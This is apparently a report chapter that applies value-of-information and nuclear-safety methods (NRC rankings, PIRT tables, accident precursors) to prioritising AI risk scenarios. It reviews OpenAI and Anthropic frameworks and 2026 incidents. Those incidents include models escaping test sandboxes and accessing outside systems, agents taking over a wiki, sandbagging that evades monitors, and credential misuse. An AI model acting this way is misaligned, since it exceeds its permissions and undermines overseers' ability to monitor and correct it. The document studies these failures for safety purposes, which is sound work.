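Suppose a team is comparing three scenarios that differ only in what prevention would cost. Each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is therefore 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million for each, so they tie in a ranking by expected damage.

- *A power cut, which costs 20 to prevent.* Prevention costs more than the expected loss, so without an analysis the team accepts the risk, at an expected cost of 10. A perfect analysis would reveal whether the loss was coming, and the team would pay the 20 only in the 1 case in 100 when it was. The expected cost falls to 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so the analysis is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8.
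- *A data theft, which costs 5 to prevent.* Prevention is cheaper than the expected loss, so the team pays for it anyway. A perfect analysis would save that money in 99 cases out of 100 and reduce the expected cost to 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. It is worth 5 − 0.05 = 4.95.
- *Misuse of published weights, which nobody can prevent.* The expected cost is 10 with or without an analysis, so the analysis is worth 0.

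The example assumes that the analysis is never wrong and finishes in time, that prevention always works, that the team can wait for the result before paying, and that it cares only about the average outcome. The figures also leave out the time each analysis takes. If studying the power cut took four weeks and studying the theft took one, the team would gain 2.45 per week of work on the power cut and 4.95 per week of work on the theft, so it should study the theft first.

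Even if nobody can prevent a loss, analysing it may help people prepare for it or persuade a developer not to publish the next model's weights. Before a model is released, its developer can nearly always prevent misuse by not releasing it, though this may be expensive.

Real analyses contain errors, which can greatly change their value. Suppose an analysis misses half of the real threats and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the harmless cases. For the power cut, the team would pay for prevention 5.45 per cent of the time, at an expected cost of 1.09, and the missed threats would add an expected loss of 5. The analysis is then worth 10 − 6.09 = 3.91. For the data theft, it is worth nothing because the team would take the precaution whatever the analysis found. Even after an all-clear, the expected loss would be about 5.3, more than the 5 that prevention costs.

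Most studies of AI scenarios can show only whether a disaster is more or less likely than people thought, not whether it will happen. Spending 20 to prevent the power cut makes sense if the cut is more than 2 per cent likely. If the team thinks the true figure is either 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, finding out which has no value, because it would accept the risk either way. Now suppose there is a 1 in 11 chance that the true figure is 10 per cent, and otherwise it is 0.1 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but at 10 per cent the expected loss is 100, so a study that settled the matter would be worth (100 − 20) ÷ 11, or about 7.3. A good study can therefore be worth more when the team knows less about the scenario.

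All of these calculations need probabilities, which AI teams mostly lack. A team can still use the idea by writing down what it would do after each result an analysis could plausibly produce. If it would do the same thing in every case, the team should study something else.

### How the NRC ranked safety issues

The NRC spent almost two decades ranking its work by benefit and cost. A *generic safety issue* is a possible weakness that affects many reactors, such as a type of valve that might stick. NRC staff had ranked these issues with a point system. According to the NRC's *Generic Issues Program Current and Historical Procedures*, they decided this system was too subjective after the Three Mile Island accident raised many new issues. They replaced it with a numerical method and published the results in the report NUREG-0933.

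In December 1982, NRC staff said they judged each issue by its importance to safety and the cost of developing and carrying out a solution. Where they could, they calculated a Value-Impact Score, which compared the expected reduction in risk with that cost. The size of the risk limited how far the score could raise or lower an issue's priority. An issue always ranked HIGH if its estimated risk exceeded any of several thresholds, such as a large-scale core melt once in 100,000 reactor-years. The NRC's *Priority Ranking Numerical Thresholds Used in Prioritizations Completed Before June 30, 1993* sets the other limits as shares of those thresholds.

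| Estimated risk, as a share of the HIGH threshold | Possible priority |
|---|---|
| Above 100% | HIGH |
| 10% to 100% | HIGH or MEDIUM |
| 1% to 10% | MEDIUM or LOW |
| Below 1% | No higher than LOW |

For example, an issue that added 2 × 10⁻⁶ core melts per reactor-year would reach 20 per cent of the threshold and rank at least MEDIUM, however expensive the solution. If an issue added 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 5 per cent of the threshold, cost could determine the rank. If that issue affected 40 reactors with 20 years left to run, solving it would avoid 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 40 × 20 = 0.0004 core melts. A $2 million solution would score 20 times as high as a $40 million one.

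Staff could also rank an issue HIGH when "extraordinary uncertainty" suggested that its risk might well exceed a threshold. Uncertainty could therefore raise an issue's priority, as it should under a value-of-information approach.

In 1993, the NRC raised its thresholds because it had decided that they left too much margin for initial uncertainty and were causing work that did not make plants safer. It also told staff to look harder for special reasons to rank an issue above its score.

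This was a sensible correction, but work that changes nothing can still be worth doing. In the power-cut example, a perfect analysis finds nothing to prevent 99 times out of 100 and is still worth 9.8 on average. The NRC had to judge whether more of its studies were fruitless than the risks justified. That required a record of how earlier studies had turned out, which few AI developers could produce.

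The score works better for issues with a known solution than for open research. When NRC staff ranked a research programme on melted cores, they had to guess what it might lead to. They based their cost estimates on vents that filter radioactive gas and structures that catch molten fuel, though the NRC's *Consideration of Degraded or Melted Cores in Safety Review* says the research might suggest completely different approaches. An AI team that ranked a study of deceptive models by the cost of today's safeguards would have the same difficulty, since the study might be meant to find cheaper ones.

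A general ranking can also be wrong for a particular plant. In a 1984 letter, *Availability of NUREG-0933*, the NRC suggested that plant owners review even the issues it had ranked LOW or DROP, in case some mattered more at their own plants. A high rank also did not guarantee that the work would be finished. The watchdog group POGO complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that 76 high-priority improvements remained undone across at least 62 plants. It added that one issue, the performance of the sumps that collect water for emergency cooling, had reappeared four times since the NRC declared it resolved.

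The NRC gave up the four-level ranking after 1999 and from then on considered every issue that passed its initial screening highly significant.

### Ranking by importance and ignorance

Reactor engineers also choose what to research using a *phenomena identification and ranking table* (PIRT). The NRC and its contractors developed the method in the late 1980s, when they needed to know how far to trust computer simulations of accidents. A simulation of a pipe break involves dozens of physical processes, and nobody could afford experiments on all of them.

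A panel of experts agrees on a scenario and on the result that matters, such as the highest temperature the fuel reaches. The panel then lists the phenomena that could affect that result and rates how important each one is, usually as high, medium or low. It also rates how well people understand each phenomenon, either on the same scale or as known, partially known or unknown. Research money goes first to phenomena that are important and poorly understood.

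An invented table for the phishing scenario shows how this could work for AI. The result that matters is the chance that an attack reaches the grid.

| Phenomenon | Importance | Knowledge | Research priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing the model's messages are | High | High | Low, because tests already exist |
| How quickly staff report a suspicious message | High | Medium | Medium |
| Whether the model changes its approach after the defences block it | High | Low | High |
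| How the model performs in rarely used languages | Low | Low | Low |

In 2008 the NRC published a set of these tables for a proposed helium-cooled, high-temperature reactor. The panel on accidents singled out air entering the reactor, which could badly damage the core and its supporting structures "however unlikely" the accident was. The panel on graphite, which makes up much of the core, gave priority to how the material slowly deforms under stress and radiation. This deformation was important to the reactor's safety, and there was little data on the new grades of graphite the designers wanted to use.

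A phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) is a rough substitute for calculating the value of information. A phenomenon that experts rate high for importance and low for knowledge could change the answer and could still turn out in very different ways. The experts don't need to estimate the probability of the accident, which makes the method attractive for AI. But the table doesn't record what research would cost or whether it would succeed. A low knowledge rating can mean that nobody has studied the question or that nobody knows how to. The table also covers only one scenario, so a team has to choose the scenario before it can begin.

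### Asking which questions would change people's minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, was an early attempt to measure the value of information about catastrophic AI risk. The researchers looked for questions about the near future whose answers would most help people judge whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) and drew 75 questions from the interviews.

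Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each answer was and how likely extinction would be after it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and the chance of a certain event by 2030 at 10 per cent. Asking whether it will happen is informative if the extinction estimate would rise to 5.5 per cent after the event and fall to 0.5 per cent without it, but useless for this purpose if the estimate would stay at 1 per cent either way.

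The researchers compared the questions from their interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The highly rated questions included some about serious incidents short of extinction, such as a "warning shot" in which AI systems take administrative control away from people.

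Nine times a small amount of information may still be small. The estimates also came from only eight people, who were predicting how their own opinions would change, which people do not always do well. The study suggests that asking experts what would change their minds produces better questions than choosing them by popularity. However, it measured changes in belief, and an answer can change someone's beliefs without changing any decision.

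The institute's later work bears more directly on decisions. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4 per cent if governments and developers then adopted safeguards such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

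By these figures, the safeguards would save at least 0.011 × 100,000 = 1,100 expected lives a year once models had the ability, but at most a small fraction of that before then. Testing for the ability was therefore valuable. Most of the experts did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that one already had. This scenario was tractable in all three senses, since people could measure the ability, reduce the danger and act on the result.

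### Whether a risk should have to be measurable

OpenAI requires a Tracked Category to be measurable, so a risk that nobody knows how to test doesn't qualify, but the same risk goes to the top of a PIRT if it is also important.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because having a test is different from knowing the result. OpenAI has tests for cyberattack skills, but it does not know the results for each new model in advance. A ready-made test makes information easier to get, which is a good reason to count measurability in a risk's favour but not to exclude every risk without a test. Suppose effort and benefit are measured in the same units, and running an existing test takes 1 unit of effort and improves a decision by 2, for a gain of 1. Trying to build a test for a poorly understood risk takes 3 units, has an even chance of success and would improve a decision by 9.8 if it worked. The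 expected gain is 0.5 × 9.8 − 3 = 1.9, so trying to build the new test is the better choice.

OpenAI's defence is that it uses Tracked Categories to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. For each one, OpenAI sets "thresholds we can measure". If nobody could measure a threshold, it wouldn't trigger any safeguards, and a developer could claim that its model was below the threshold without any outsider being able to show otherwise.

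Events in 2026 support this defence. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security standards. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. A company is unlikely to accept such expense and delays because of a vague concern.

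But a measured threshold was only part of the reason for OpenAI's changes that summer. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and it attributed its new caution to both the evidence about Astra and an incident involving its own models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes the models breaking out of a test environment and attacking the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident resembles what OpenAI calls long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. OpenAI had left that ability out of its Tracked Categories, and it learned about the danger from an accident instead of a test.

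Measurability is therefore a reasonable requirement for a rule that triggers safeguards automatically, but a bad one for deciding what to study. OpenAI could in principle use its Research Categories to separate the two decisions.

### What became of the Research Categories

In 2025 OpenAI promised to research each of these categories and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It also listed a possible response for each category and said it would prioritise nuclear research because nuclear risks were likely to be much more severe. As written, these plans are close to a PIRT. The table compares them with what followed.

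| Research Category | Possible response listed in 2025 | What OpenAI had published by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | Find a way around it, or assume the model's true score is higher | Outside test results in July; its own tests in September |
| Undermining safeguards | Make sure the safeguards withstand it | Outside test results in July; its own sabotage tests in September |
| Long-range autonomy | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment | No separate update in July; new controls after the Hugging Face incident |
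| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Make it a Tracked Category | No separate update in July; related dangers covered under "loss of control" in the Frontier Governance Framework |
| Nuclear and radiological | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government | No separate update in July; covered with other weapons in the Frontier Governance Framework |

The two categories that received most attention were the ones that could make OpenAI's other tests unreliable. Outside evaluators did much of the testing. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations* found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), Apollo gave the GPT-5.6 Sol model an incentive to answer wrongly, and its accuracy did not drop. In another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, though, the model completely misunderstood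 the test's purpose in about 70 per cent of samples. It may behave differently when it understands a test, so the unchanged accuracy is only partly reassuring.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Sol could secretly carry out unwanted actions during an ordinary task. Monitors given only the model's actions were much less reliable than those also given its reasoning.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a more worrying result, which was that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This result is about what Astra can do on instruction, whereas Apollo tested what Sol does when it has something to gain. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Still, Astra's ability to underperform undetected matters because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System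 Card* (2026) concludes from the company's tests that Astra is below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and a low score is less convincing if evaluators can't tell whether a model is trying.

This is a strong argument for studying risks before anyone can measure them well. In a PIRT, sandbagging would have ranked as important and poorly understood, although it did not meet OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category.

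The Research Categories have closed only part of the gap. Three of the five had no update of their own in July, and OpenAI listed possible responses without setting thresholds to trigger them. Some risks, such as persuasion, never got into the second tier. The blogger thezvi found OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, and reported that OpenAI's own model o3 recommended restoring it at least as a Research Category.

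It is also unclear who is responsible for the categories now. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. Those are the three Tracked Categories. The spokesperson did not mention the Research Categories, though others may well be working on them.

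OpenAI has since moved some of this work outside the Preparedness Framework, which it promised in August to revise. In September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It presented this as an early guideline and is still working on a formal version.

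Both proposals use events as triggers instead of a capability threshold. OpenAI would report a misaligned action once it happened, and write a safety document before a training run continued. A developer can therefore require work on a risk it cannot yet measure, as long as it can observe the event that triggers the work.

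## Checking for missed scenarios and reopening discarded ones

A team can rank, screen and group only the scenarios that somebody has written down. It also needs to find the scenarios missing from its list, and to notice when one it reasonably discarded has become important. Experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing gaps in a list, even when they know the subject well.

### The car that would not start

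In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches.

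| Branch | Full tree | Shorter tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Removed |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Removed |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1 | Removed |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 |

People who saw the full tree gave the three removed causes 39 failures in every 100, and put about 8 under "all other problems". The group with the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put 14 there and gave most of the rest to the battery and the fuel system. Experienced car mechanics, who knew about ignition systems, also put far too few failures under "other".

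Vague branches may explain some of the error. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that someone who sees no branch for the starting system may reasonably count a bad connection as a battery problem. The habit of starting from equal shares, which Fox and Clemen studied, would also make people put too little under "other". Whatever the cause, an AI team that asks experts how much risk lies outside its list will probably get an answer that is too low. This affects Kaplan and Garrick's extra category for everything nobody has thought of, because analysts have to judge its probability while looking at a list of everything else.

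### Estimating how many scenarios are missing

One way to avoid this bias is to have two teams write lists without seeing each other's, then compare them. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ scenarios and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios and another lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its 30 are probably about half of all the scenarios, which makes the total about 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten are missing.

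The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to think of. Neither is likely in AI safety, where people read the same papers and companies borrow from one another's frameworks. If the two lists had 28 scenarios in common, the estimated total would be 43. The teams would have found 42 and would conclude that they had missed only one, but their lists might overlap only because they had read the same things. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. A team would learn more by recruiting people with a different background, such as fraud investigators or power-station operators.

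### How Anthropic argues that its list is complete

In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that its eight sabotage pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and mitigations, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". It did not claim that the eight were a sufficient list, and said that nobody deeply understands the range of such risks.

If someone thought of a ninth pathway that the existing monitoring would catch, Anthropic could reasonably say that this claim had covered it all along, because a missing scenario matters much less if something already stops it. But Anthropic can test its safeguards only against scenarios it has imagined, so the tests provide little evidence about scenarios that nobody has listed and that the safeguards would not stop.

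By August, Anthropic had turned the argument into a series of eight claims, and the seventh has the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". The argument divides the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour into three parts:

R = R(listed) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered)

R(listed) is unintended harm that occurs through one of the eight pathways. R(unlisted) is unintended harm that occurs through any other route. R(engineered) is harm from a model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave. Most of the claims concern R(listed), which Anthropic divides by type of misalignment. For each type, it considers the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

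Claim 7 is that R(unlisted), the risk from unlisted pathways, is low. Anthropic essentially reasons that it has searched carefully for routes to catastrophe and has a strong case against each one it found. But total risk is the sum of three parts, so good evidence about the listed pathways cannot make up for a mistake about the unlisted ones. If each part contributed one unit of harm, eliminating all the risk from the eight listed pathways would still leave two-thirds of the total.

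In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts several of the other claims but rejects this one. He compares the eight pathways with the examples used to test a machine-learning model. Developers keep these examples out of training because a good score on familiar examples is weak evidence of how the model will do on new ones. Anthropic designed its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so their strength against those pathways does not show how well they would work against an unforeseen one. The pathways would be a better test if Anthropic had not considered them when designing the safeguards.

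This is the best objection to Claim 7, and a developer could test it by finalising its safeguards, asking outsiders to write new pathways, and checking how many the safeguards would stop. If the safeguards stopped 19 out of 20, the February claim about similar mitigations would have real support.

A developer can also make a list look more complete by narrowing its subject. Anthropic's February threat model included harm a model causes inadvertently, such as through an innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting. Mowshowitz points out that the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. The narrower definition is easier to reason about, but it leaves the mistakes for someone else to analyse.

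### What an outside reviewer can check

METR reviewed the August argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

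Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. A reviewer with only the developer's document can find weak arguments in it but has little means of discovering what the developer never looked at. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on extensive private data.

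More generally, outsiders have few firm claims to check. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing AI companies has advanced faster than the science. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Anthropic has taken a step towards structured claims by numbering its own, since a critic can at least identify the one that fails.

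METR also has to choose which scenarios to analyse. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. It concentrated on *rogue deployments*, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. According to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR analysed 44 incidents of misalignment and concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them very robust. The report explicitly left out indirect ways AI might undermine human control.

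| Assessment | What it covers | How it treats everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Eight sabotage pathways, including innocent mistakes | Claims that similar mitigations address most of it |
| Anthropic, August | Eight misalignment pathways, excluding honest mistakes | Claims that the remaining risk is low |
| METR, May | Rogue deployments at four companies | Excludes indirect undermining of human control |

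METR's subject is closest to one of Anthropic's eight pathways, the one in which a model runs unsupervised inside the company. Indirect undermining would presumably include some of the others, such as deliberately poor safety research. METR's approach is more careful, because readers can see what it left out and don't have to accept any claim about the omissions. But they could still mistake a finding about rogue deployments for one about misalignment in general.

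### The 2026 incidents

Events in the summer of 2026 tested these lists. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which several models under cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated test environment and reached live systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

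OpenAI and Anthropic had both assumed that their models could not reach the outside world. OpenAI had relied on its isolated environment. Anthropic had relied on one built by an evaluation partner, and Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected that environment to the open internet. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

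None of Anthropic's eight pathways described these events. The closest was a model escaping to outside computers, but that pathway concerns a model copying itself and operating independently. Anthropic had also defined sabotage as tampering with the organisation that uses the model, whereas the victims here were other organisations. Its four threat models did not include cyberattacks either, which Mowshowitz finds odd. OpenAI had at least named the relevant ability, long-range autonomy, but put it in its second tier.

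This doesn't prove that Anthropic's February claim was false, because the claim was about catastrophic risk and the incidents were not catastrophes. The claim also covered unlisted pathways that similar mitigations would address. The incidents weaken that part more, because monitoring was one of the main mitigations and it did not reveal them when they happened. Anthropic's August list of monitoring measures has a separate entry for evaluations, which the February list lacked.

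Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search for incidents missed one. Staff had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. METR's review proved useful before METR had read any transcripts, because in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a further set that the scan had overlooked, and it contained a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review by Claude. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

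The fourth incident took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. In that report, Anthropic said its security monitoring had detected no incident that could conceivably be related to a model pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. That may still be true, since the model was working on what its instructions presented as an exercise. But a clean record is weak evidence if the search would have missed most incidents. If people would notice only one incident in 100, the upper limit on the annual rate after *n* clean years rises from 3/*n* to 300/*n*.

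A gap in a known safeguard can also go unnoticed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over 11 months. Anthropic had listed both the scenario and the safeguard, but the safeguard was not working everywhere. Anthropic revised its February verdict as a result.

SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes Anthropic's higher August rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to the cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz explains more precisely that the claims taken together supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. This was sensible because an event that nobody predicted is evidence about the quality of the scenario list and the monitoring, even if it does not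 make any particular pathway more likely.

### Learning from near misses

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in Anthropic's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents about earlier models, but nobody had analysed what would happen if a model with these faults had internet access that its developers did not know about.

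Engineers use the term *precursor* for a minor event that contains some of the steps of a serious accident. The Three Mile Island accident had a precursor in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators misread the water level and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, someone noticed the valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake at a higher power could uncover the fuel. The warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, who made that mistake 18 months later.

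The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. For each event, analysts calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given what went wrong. They set the failure probability to 1 for everything that failed and use the ordinary failure rates for everything else.

Suppose a plant loses its main water supply and one of its two emergency pumps fails to start. If the other pump fails 1 time in 100 and the last backup fails 1 time in 50, then:

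P(core damage | event) = 1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁴

If whatever stopped the first pump could also affect the second, the analysts use a higher figure for the second.

Sometimes equipment is out of order but isn't needed during that time. Analysts then calculate how much the fault added to the chance of core damage while it lasted. If a broken pump raises the frequency of core damage from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year and stays broken for 30 days, it adds 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ × 30/365, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵, to the chance of core damage.

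The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least 10⁻⁶, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 10⁻³. The minimum is higher for some routine shutdowns. Both invented events would be precursors, but not significant ones. The calculation does not include actual harm, so an event that hurt nobody can rank high if only one defence was left.

AI developers can't calculate such a figure because they don't have failure rates for their safeguards. They can still ask which defences failed in an incident and which remained. In Anthropic's four cases, the isolation had failed and nobody noticed at the time. The main protections left were the models' pursuit of only a narrow task and their limited abilities. METR's reviewers also thought the low risk in August depended mainly on limited abilities. Because that protection weakens as models improve, the incidents deserve more attention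 than the damage they did would suggest.

A single precursor can also change an estimate a great deal. Suppose a team thinks a safeguard fails once in 1,000 years, but allows a 1 in 100 chance that it fails once in ten. If it fails in the first year, the two possibilities become about equally likely:

(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50

The team now expects the safeguard to fail about 0.05 times a year, up from about 0.002. Any scenario discarded because this safeguard seemed reliable is therefore about 25 times as likely as the team had thought.

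Precursors help only the people who hear about them. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed its incident. But Glyn Moody describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board (*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, 2026). Moody says OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months before disclosing it. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what people have actually observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

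### Deciding which oddities to investigate

Developers see far more strange behaviour than they can investigate. In February, Anthropic said it was more likely to assign a well-staffed team to a major problem, such as models exploiting flaws in their tasks to earn rewards, than to investigate rarer failures with "no clear path to catastrophe".

Judged by value of information, a team should usually study a common fault before a rare one. A common fault is easier to reproduce and correct, and the correction helps more people. Review time is also limited. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude's internal coding work was flagging about 10,000 cases a week. Spending ten minutes on each would have required more than 40 full-time staff, and most of the cases would have been false alarms. Anthropic instead used models to filter and summarise the cases, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full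 transcripts a week.

The phrase "no clear path" is a problem because a scenario that everyone has missed will have no clear path when its first signs appear. Staff who sort incidents by whether they fit a known route to catastrophe will tend to confirm the list they already have. The operators at Davis-Besse, for example, might have seen no path to catastrophe because their reactor was unharmed. The NRC partly avoids this problem because its analysts can put almost any event into an existing PRA model and see how close it came to core damage.

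In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways the user had not intended, though slightly more often than the previous model did. This looks more important now because it resembles, on a small scale, the unauthorised access that came to light in the summer. But the resemblance is easy to see in hindsight. Anthropic had recorded many other oddities, and nobody knows how many would have been worth investigating. Anthropic had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model, and it warned that they might miss subtle cases.

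Reading a small random sample would reduce the problem with little extra work. Suppose the researcher also read 20 transcripts a week, chosen at random from the pool nobody planned to investigate. If 1 in 1,000 of the transcripts in that pool showed an unknown kind of failure, the chance of reading at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁴⁰, or about 65 per cent. The researcher would still have to recognise the failure as important, but would not need to know in advance what to look for.

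### When to reopen a discarded scenario

Analysts should also decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Anthropic did this in February for its sabotage assessment. It listed the claims that its low rating depended on, with examples of circumstances that would cast doubt on each. The table gives five of them.

| What the rating depends on | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| Staff have audited every widely used model | Anthropic puts a newly fine-tuned model into broad use |
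| Models cannot reliably evade the safeguards | A new model scores above 60 per cent on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage |
| Staff can see what models are doing | Fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully observe a model in a setting where a pathway clearly applies |
| People take part in critical safety research | Models do nearly all of the important work in one area, and no expert routinely reviews it in depth |
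| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one |

These triggers are useful because each is tied to a reason for the low rating, and several are specific enough for an outsider to check. Anthropic expects nearly every newly fine-tuned model to meet the first one, so in practice it works as a schedule for repeating the audit. Some of the others would give warning between audits.

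However, if someone discovered a ninth pathway, none of the triggers in the table would require Anthropic to revisit the claim that the first eight were representative. The closest trigger is an "egregiously misaligned action" by a model that has already passed an audit, but the action must raise the risk from one of the listed pathways. The summer incidents might not have qualified. The table also doesn't mention accidents at other companies, although OpenAI's accident led Anthropic to search its own records. A harmful event that fits no existing pathway should be a trigger, whichever company's model was involved.

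Someone also has to decide whether a trigger has been met. In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. A developer that applies its own triggers has a reason to read them narrowly, because reopening a question may delay a release.

A developer can also change its thresholds. By August, Anthropic had revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them when a model is about to cross a threshold. A developer could address part of this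 concern by publishing the old and new wording together and stating whether any current model would have crossed the old threshold.

The trigger for reopening an individual scenario should follow from the reason for discarding it. In the phishing example, the team could drop the five electricity companies that can quickly disconnect their grid equipment, because their combined chance was half the cut-off. The team should look again if one of the companies loses that ability or if a disconnection fails in a drill. It should also look again if the group grows to ten companies, because the combined chance would then reach the cut-off even though no company had become less safe.

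If the team set a scenario aside because no model had the necessary ability, it should reopen the scenario when a test shows that a model now does. If the team set it aside because no analysis could change a decision, the trigger for reopening it might be a new safeguard that somebody could adopt. Each trigger also needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it, or a warning can remain under study for years, as TEPCO's tsunami estimate did.

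## Combining the rules in one procedure

The order of the steps affects the result because a scenario that a team drops early never gets the closer look that a later step would have given it. Two published procedures specify an order. One comes from systems engineering, and Wisakanto and colleagues designed the other for AI.

### Eight phases for a large system

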